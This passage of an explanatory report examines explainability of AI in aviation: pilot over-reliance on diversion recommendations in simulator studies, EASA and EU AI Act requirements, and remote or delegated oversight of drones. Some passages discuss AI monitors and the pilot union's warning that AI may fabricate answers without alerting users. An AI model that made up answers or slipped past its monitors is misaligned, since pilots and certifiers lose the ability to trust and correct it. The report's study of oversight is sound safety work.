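Pilots with recommendations did significantly worse than pilots with the plain table. Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who ignored the ranking and worked out their own options. The evidence that continuous support is better than recommendations is much weaker. If the two were equally good, a gap of six to four or wider in favor of continuous support would turn up about 30 percent of the time.

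The coloured figures also caused a problem. Berlin, a better choice than Hanover, had a slightly wet runway, which the system marked in red. The pilots knew this was harmless, but many found the red hard to ignore, and one admitted that it had made Hanover look more attractive. The marking was accurate and easy to read, but it made a minor fact seem far too important.

The AI saved time in one emergency, an engine failure. Pilots with any of the AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, although the 85-second gain for recommendations alone narrowly missed statistical significance. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this difference also narrowly missed significance. Many pilots with both kinds of support had already chosen Casablanca for urgent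 cases, so the recommendation only had to confirm their choice.

No group received recommendations without the coloured criteria that explained them, so the experiment shows only the combined effect of recommendations and explanations. Seventeen pilots wanted an explanation of exactly what the figures covered, for instance whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. Only three wanted to know why the system had recommended a particular airport, though half the pilots had received no recommendations.

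### Supporting the pilot's reasoning from the start

Zhang and colleagues argue that recommendations encourage people to reason backwards. The pilot starts from the recommendation, "Hanover", and looks for anything wrong with it, so they can easily overlook a problem that the display doesn't show. Continuous support is meant to let pilots start from the situation and reach their own conclusion. Some ARTIMATION students liked the heat map for a similar reason, as it showed where aircraft could go and left the students to find a solution.

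This worked best in the heart attack case, where pilots could use a plan they had made in cruise. It worked less well after the engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine and the aircraft had flown farther along by then. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, so their plans were of little use.

Some of the pilots wanted to see a recommendation only after they had made up their minds, much as a captain might let the first officer speak first, but Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the controller has decided. A late recommendation keeps the pilot's judgement independent but can delay the decision if it differs from the pilot's choice, and some ARTIMATION students began to doubt their own solutions when the tool's did not match. The independent check seems worth the time for a diversion with an hour's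 fuel to spare, but probably not for two aircraft a few minutes apart.

Continuous support only partly counts as operational explainability. An entry such as "Berlin: runway wet" is a result and doesn't explain how the system reached it. Showing the limit that turned a figure red does explain that result, but the rest of the table is information about airports. The support may still serve part of the purpose of an explanation, because pilots who use the system on every flight learn how it evaluates airports before they need it in an emergency. EASA would call this latent explainability.

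A system that only highlights possible problems would probably be classified as Level 1A, so a company could avoid the operational explainability objectives by removing the recommendation. But half the pilots who had only continuous support still overlooked the traffic in Hanover.

An even lighter form of support is to alert pilots only when something is going wrong. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues had 23 pilots fly simulated versions of real fatal accidents with an agent that gave occasional alerts. The alerts greatly improved safety. With a careless design, however, false statements from a language model could increase the number of fatal accidents.

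### Small samples and rare failures

The groups in these experiments are too small to settle most design questions. If the true rates of over-reliance were 75 percent with recommendations and 50 percent with continuous support, researchers would need about 58 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Zhang and colleagues had eight in each group, and found recruitment difficult even though they paid each pilot 150 euros for a session of about 90 minutes. Thirty of their 32 pilots were first officers, so the results may not hold for experienced captains.

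Simulators also leave out things that affect how people use explanations. Zhang's pilots flew alone, so no colleague could mention the traffic. Controllers in ARTIMATION dealt with one conflict at a time and had no other aircraft to manage. In MAHALO, the simulation paused while controllers rated the advice. An explanation that looks harmless under these conditions could seriously distract a controller in a busy sector. Controllers might also welcome some seemingly unnecessary explanations after a shift change.

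The hardest problem is probably that failures are rare. The MAHALO controllers completed 576 runs. If an AI gave dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases, an experiment of that size would have a less than even chance of including an example. Researchers therefore have to plant mistakes, and good ones are surprisingly hard to design. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to object to Casablanca, because pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred to stay in Europe. In the experiment, 31 of 32 chose it, including seven of the eight who had no AI. In the engine failure, 30 of 32 chose the same Paris airport. That left one decision per pilot that could reveal over-reliance.

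Planted mistakes also make the system seem less reliable than it would be in service. Someone testing an AI in a laboratory who sees it fail in one case out of three has much more reason to be suspicious than a pilot who has had two years of sound advice from it, so over-reliance could well be worse in service than in the simulator. EASA requires the system's outputs and the end user's interactions with them to be recorded. An airline could use these records to check for over-reliance by counting how many bad recommendations its crews accepted.

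## What regulators and standards require

EASA made both kinds of explainability a certification requirement in April 2022, four months after it first named them. It used a special condition, an extra requirement that an authority writes when a design has features the existing rules did not foresee. Several applicants had proposed to build trained neural networks into their products, and EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) explains that the specifications for small aeroplanes had no adequate provisions on AI explainability or ethics.

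The condition requires an applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in Issue 01 of the concept paper. This made non-binding guidance compulsory for projects under the condition. EASA attached no separate means of compliance, so the applicant and the agency had to agree on what would be sufficient. EASA also held no new consultation, because it had already consulted on Issue 01 for ten weeks in 2021.

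In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection, as likely early candidates for approval. EASA lists better traffic detection as an example of Level 1A. If that classification holds, the applicant would have to explain the model to EASA but would not have to give pilots any new explanations. Development explainability may therefore be tested in a real certification project well before operational explainability is.

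### The proposal for general rules

A special condition applies only to particular projects. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a proposal meant for all of aviation. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives its full title, which refers to detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

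The specifications are general, and a second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for each field. EASA intends to amend regulations including those on air traffic management, aerodromes, and the licensing of aircrew and controllers. Licensing is relevant to explainability because pilots learn much of what they understand about a system in training.

EASA first asked for comments by 10 February 2026, but the consultation ran into March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had still not published its responses in September. The wording could therefore change before anyone has to follow it.

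The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. Issue 02 puts development explainability under AI assurance and operational explainability under human factors, so each has a natural place in the new structure. That place is clear for operational explainability. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary from a website on European drone rules, puts it in DS.AI.170, an article on human-centred design that also covers shared situational awareness, the division of tasks between human and system, and error handling.

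It is less clear whether the proposal keeps development explainability. The summary doesn't mention it, but the summary describes only four of the proposal's articles, so the omission is weak evidence that EASA dropped it. EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training press, suggest that at least some of the substance remains. The agency lists unintended behaviour, transparency and uncertain outputs among the problems the proposal addresses. It also expects organisations to keep traceable records for oversight and investigations, which is the purpose of the recording objectives in Issue 02.

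EASA was still using its old group of explainability objectives (EXP) while it reorganized other requirements. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show it moving a point about interaction with AI from ethics to EXP, and over-reliance from ethics to human factors. The second move makes sense because designers can measure over-reliance with pilots in a simulator, as the diversion experiments did, and an ethics questionnaire is a poor way to find it.

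EASA does not always separate the two kinds when it describes its framework to others. Its September 2026 paper for authorities in Asia and the Pacific has a single theme called "transparency and explainability", which covers the information that users, organisations and authorities need. The questions that EASA suggests authorities put to applicants do separate them. Those under "human role" cover alerts, explanations, override and training, while those under another heading cover the documentation, audit access and test evidence that authorities need. None of the questions is about what a trained model relies on, so an authority that used only these questions could easily miss the hangar problem.

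### When the explanation comes from another AI

EASA's position on tools could affect development explainability more than its wording on explainability does. According to 120magl, the proposal excludes AI verification tools used without independent human checks. The paper for Asian and Pacific authorities has a related principle for AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it works, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

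Some of the newer explanation methods look like tools of this kind. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is itself a trained network. Engineers might use one to find the internal patterns in a runway detector, ask a language model to name them, and submit the list as evidence that the detector ignores hangars. The certifier would then have to trust two more opaque models, and a mistake in either could hide the detector's reliance on hangars. The engineers could avoid much of this problem by using the list only to choose what to test, because a certifier can repeat a test with the hangars covered without trusting either extra model.

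### How the AI Act divides its audience

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its high-risk requirements to certified aircraft parts only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take those requirements, set out in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, into account. Because the rules need only take them into account, EASA has room to adapt the requirements to aviation, although nobody has yet settled how much.

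The Act has no general category of explainability. It spreads the relevant duties over several articles, each with its own audience:

| Article | Who needs the information | What it covers | Nearest aviation equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Authorities | Technical documentation, including the system's general logic | Development explainability |
| 12 | People who monitor the system or trace a failure | Automatic logs | The recording objectives |
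| 13 | Deployers, such as an airline | Instructions on accuracy, limits and how to interpret outputs | Parts of both kinds |
| 14 | People who oversee the system, such as pilots | Means to understand, disregard or stop it | Operational explainability |
| 86 | People whom a decision affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |

120magl pairs operational explainability with Article 13, but Article 14 is a closer match. Article 13 makes the provider (the company that supplies the AI system) give instructions to the deployer (the person or organisation that uses it under its own authority). For an airliner, the deployer is normally the airline, so a pilot may never read the instructions. They must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

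Article 13 of the Act does, however, help an airline's safety analysts, because it entitles their airline to information it can use. EASA groups these analysts with engineers, which is an awkward fit.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system while it runs be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or override that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. This last duty could be hard to meet. In the test with the closed airport at Hamburg, most pilots who received recommendations relied on them too much, even after the researchers had told them what information the system used, and a warning in the manual would probably do no better.

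Articles 13 and 14 require less than EASA's objectives for end users. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Under Issue 02, the system should provide valid explanations from Level 1B upwards. If EASA followed only the Act, it could drop its validity objective, EXP-17, and still claim to have taken both articles into account. EXP-17 is the only objective that directly concerns whether the explanation given to a pilot is true.

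The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. It postponed the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and exam scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI inside products under the EU's general product safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

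The requirements apply to aircraft only through aviation rules, so when the maker of a landing aid must comply depends on how quickly EASA and the European Commission finish those rules, not on either date. The duty to take the Act into account when writing the rules is already in force. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists it among the provisions that apply from 27 July.

### The person affected

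Article 86 gives certain people a right to an explanation even though they neither use nor examine the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the problem behind this right, which is that it is hard to tell whether a system treated someone unfairly, for instance in hiring or an application for public benefits, when nobody can find out why it reached its decision.

The right to an explanation applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one in the critical infrastructure category. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements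 of the decision.

Waller's slides list assessing training performance among the uses of AI in aviation, and Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in vocational training. Suppose a flight school uses such a system to grade simulator sessions and then removes a trainee from the course. The trainee might learn that the system gave low marks for speed control on three approaches, that these marks counted for half the final grade, and that an instructor reviewed the result without changing it.

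The trainee could dispute each of those points, for example by showing that the simulator had an instrument fault on one approach. An analysis of the network's internal features would help little with this. The instructor's display might not be enough either, because it was meant to help the instructor decide whether to accept a grade. It may not show how the school then used the grade, and the trainee's right covers the whole procedure, including what the humans did.

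Aviation guidance divides explainability into understanding the model and explaining its results to users, which leaves out people affected by a decision. EASA's new rules don't have to cover them, because Article 86 is not among the articles that Article 108 brings into aviation law. The omission does little harm for a landing aid, which makes no decisions about individuals. Passengers on a diverted flight also have no claim under Article 86 to the diversion assistant's reasons, because the assistant is not an Annex III system. But airlines also recruit pilots and monitor their performance, and AI systems for those jobs can fall under Annex III directly. An airline could therefore comply fully with EASA's explainability rules and still owe an employee an explanation under Article 86.

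Article 86 arguably applies already, because the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, has passed and the article is not among the requirements that providers of high-risk systems have to meet. But it depends on Annex III, whose requirements don't apply until December 2027, so an organisation would probably contest a claim that relied on the article before then.

### When the user is remote or absent

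The 2025 proposal stops at Level 2. EASA explores Level 3 in draft Issue 03 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules.

The draft keeps the distinction between the two kinds of explainability. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an essay on the draft's foreword and introduction, describes both kinds in much the same terms as Issue 02. The kind of oversight changes at Level 3, where EASA proposes "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them, and "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person.

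A remote supervisor sees an explanation only if an alert arrives, and a network that is confidently wrong may not raise one. False alerts are also a serious problem. In the runway detection tests by Dario's group, about three quarters of the outputs that the combined monitors rejected were correct. Someone supervising several drones with monitors of that quality would soon learn to expect false alarms. Such a supervisor first needs the explanation to help them tell whether the alert is genuine, for example by showing the camera image beside the position that the system rejected.

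With delegated oversight, the overseer is a machine that uses measurements rather than verbal explanations. For example, an independent system might monitor a delivery drone and command it to land if it drifts off its route. The people who need explanations are then the engineers who decide what the overseer should check, the certifier who approves it and the investigator who studies a crash. Most of the work of operational explainability therefore moves into development. The certifier's job also becomes harder, because they must judge whether the overseer would catch what an attentive person would have caught. A person might notice that a landing site is full of children even if nobody had listed children as a hazard.

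Mefby reports that EASA intends both arrangements to satisfy Article 14. This is plausible for remote oversight but much less so for delegated oversight, because Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons" while the system is in use. People can set the overseer's limits in advance and review its records later, but neither happens during the flight. EASA may be relying on the freedom that the phrase "taking into account" gives it. If so, it would do better to defend delegated oversight as a departure from Article 14 than to describe software as human oversight.

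The draft would also let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a fixed minimum. Since the depth of development explainability depends mainly on criticality, a system with a good average record might then need less explanation even though a failure would be just as serious. That could be reasonable if the evidence of benefit is strong, but the average may hide unusual conditions that an explanation might have revealed.

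The draft's wider scope includes symbolic systems and large language models. A symbolic system can record which facts and rules led to a conclusion, so its explanation can be faithful by construction. EASA is cautiously open to off-the-shelf large language models, under strict limits on criticality, but an applicant who buys one may be unable to run several of the checks on faithfulness.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve AI at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B until 2050. AI has advanced fast enough that companies may well apply much sooner.

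### What pilots and developers want

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, is stricter than EASA. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. It also wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers and cautions against rules that give an AI system even limited operational authority, a position that would be hard to reconcile with Level 2.

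The association wants development explainability as well as operational explainability. It would make use of a system conditional on its inner workings being open to scrutiny throughout its life. The demand is reasonable as a claim about who should protect pilots, since a crew can't check a network in flight and depends on someone else having done so. Taken literally, though, it would rule out the neural network in the landing aid, even if tests showed that the aid made landings safer, because nobody can fully track how the network turns pixels into corners.

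The association also warns that an AI system may stop giving answers at the edge of its operational design domain, or make them up without alerting the user. Better displays would not solve this problem. EASA's objectives on monitoring and alerts address the same risk, but they depend on monitors that can detect the edge of the domain.

The association's position on data could directly limit development explainability. It wants data that pilots generate protected from commercial use and from use in punishing crews, and it wants any use to depend on the pilots' collective consent. A pilot who fears discipline has good reason to oppose the recordings that investigators and airlines need. An airline that wants to measure over-reliance will probably first have to agree not to use the results against individual pilots.

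Developers have begun to advertise explainability. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. EASA selected it from 50 entries as one of ten finalists for a competition in September 2026. The company intends crews to be able to trace the system's reasoning. Because the system compares options, it would probably count as Level 1B, so a certifier would want evidence that the reasons it displays are valid as well as traceable.

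### The United States and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Its guiding principles distinguish "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. This distinction matters for explanations because an analysis of a changing model may be out of date within a week. Unlike EASA's guidance, the principles do not divide explainability by audience.

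The FAA also advises against personifying AI and prefers to treat it as a tool that people are responsible for. EASA's Level 2B, by contrast, includes a virtual co-pilot that gives reasons and considers counterarguments. Under the FAA's approach, this exchange would be a display function, and the designer would have to show that it helps the pilot make good decisions. The same requirement would be useful for EASA's version, because a fluent argument from a machine can persuade a pilot for the wrong reasons.

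Manufacturers who sell on both sides of the Atlantic would prefer one set of detailed methods. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and approving aviation products that contain AI. Authorities could accept it as a way of meeting their rules for machine learning, as they do DO-178C for conventional software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that the standard was still in development in June 2026, with a target date of December 2026.

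A standard for the development process can help more with development explainability than with cockpit messages. For example, it could describe how to show that a network does not depend on the background of an image. The wording and timing of an explanation for a pilot belong more to human factors. EXP-17 involves both kinds of work, because the evidence comes from experiments on the model while the claim appears on a display. If the standard's writers leave it to human factors specialists, and those specialists assume that the engineers have dealt with it, the objective may still have no means of compliance.

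*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* criticises both ED-324 and the European proposal for having no test of whether the documents that govern an AI system are complete. The criticism also applies to explainability. An applicant can satisfy everyone on its list of people who need an explanation, but nothing in the process reveals whether someone is missing from that list, such as the trainee with the poor grade.
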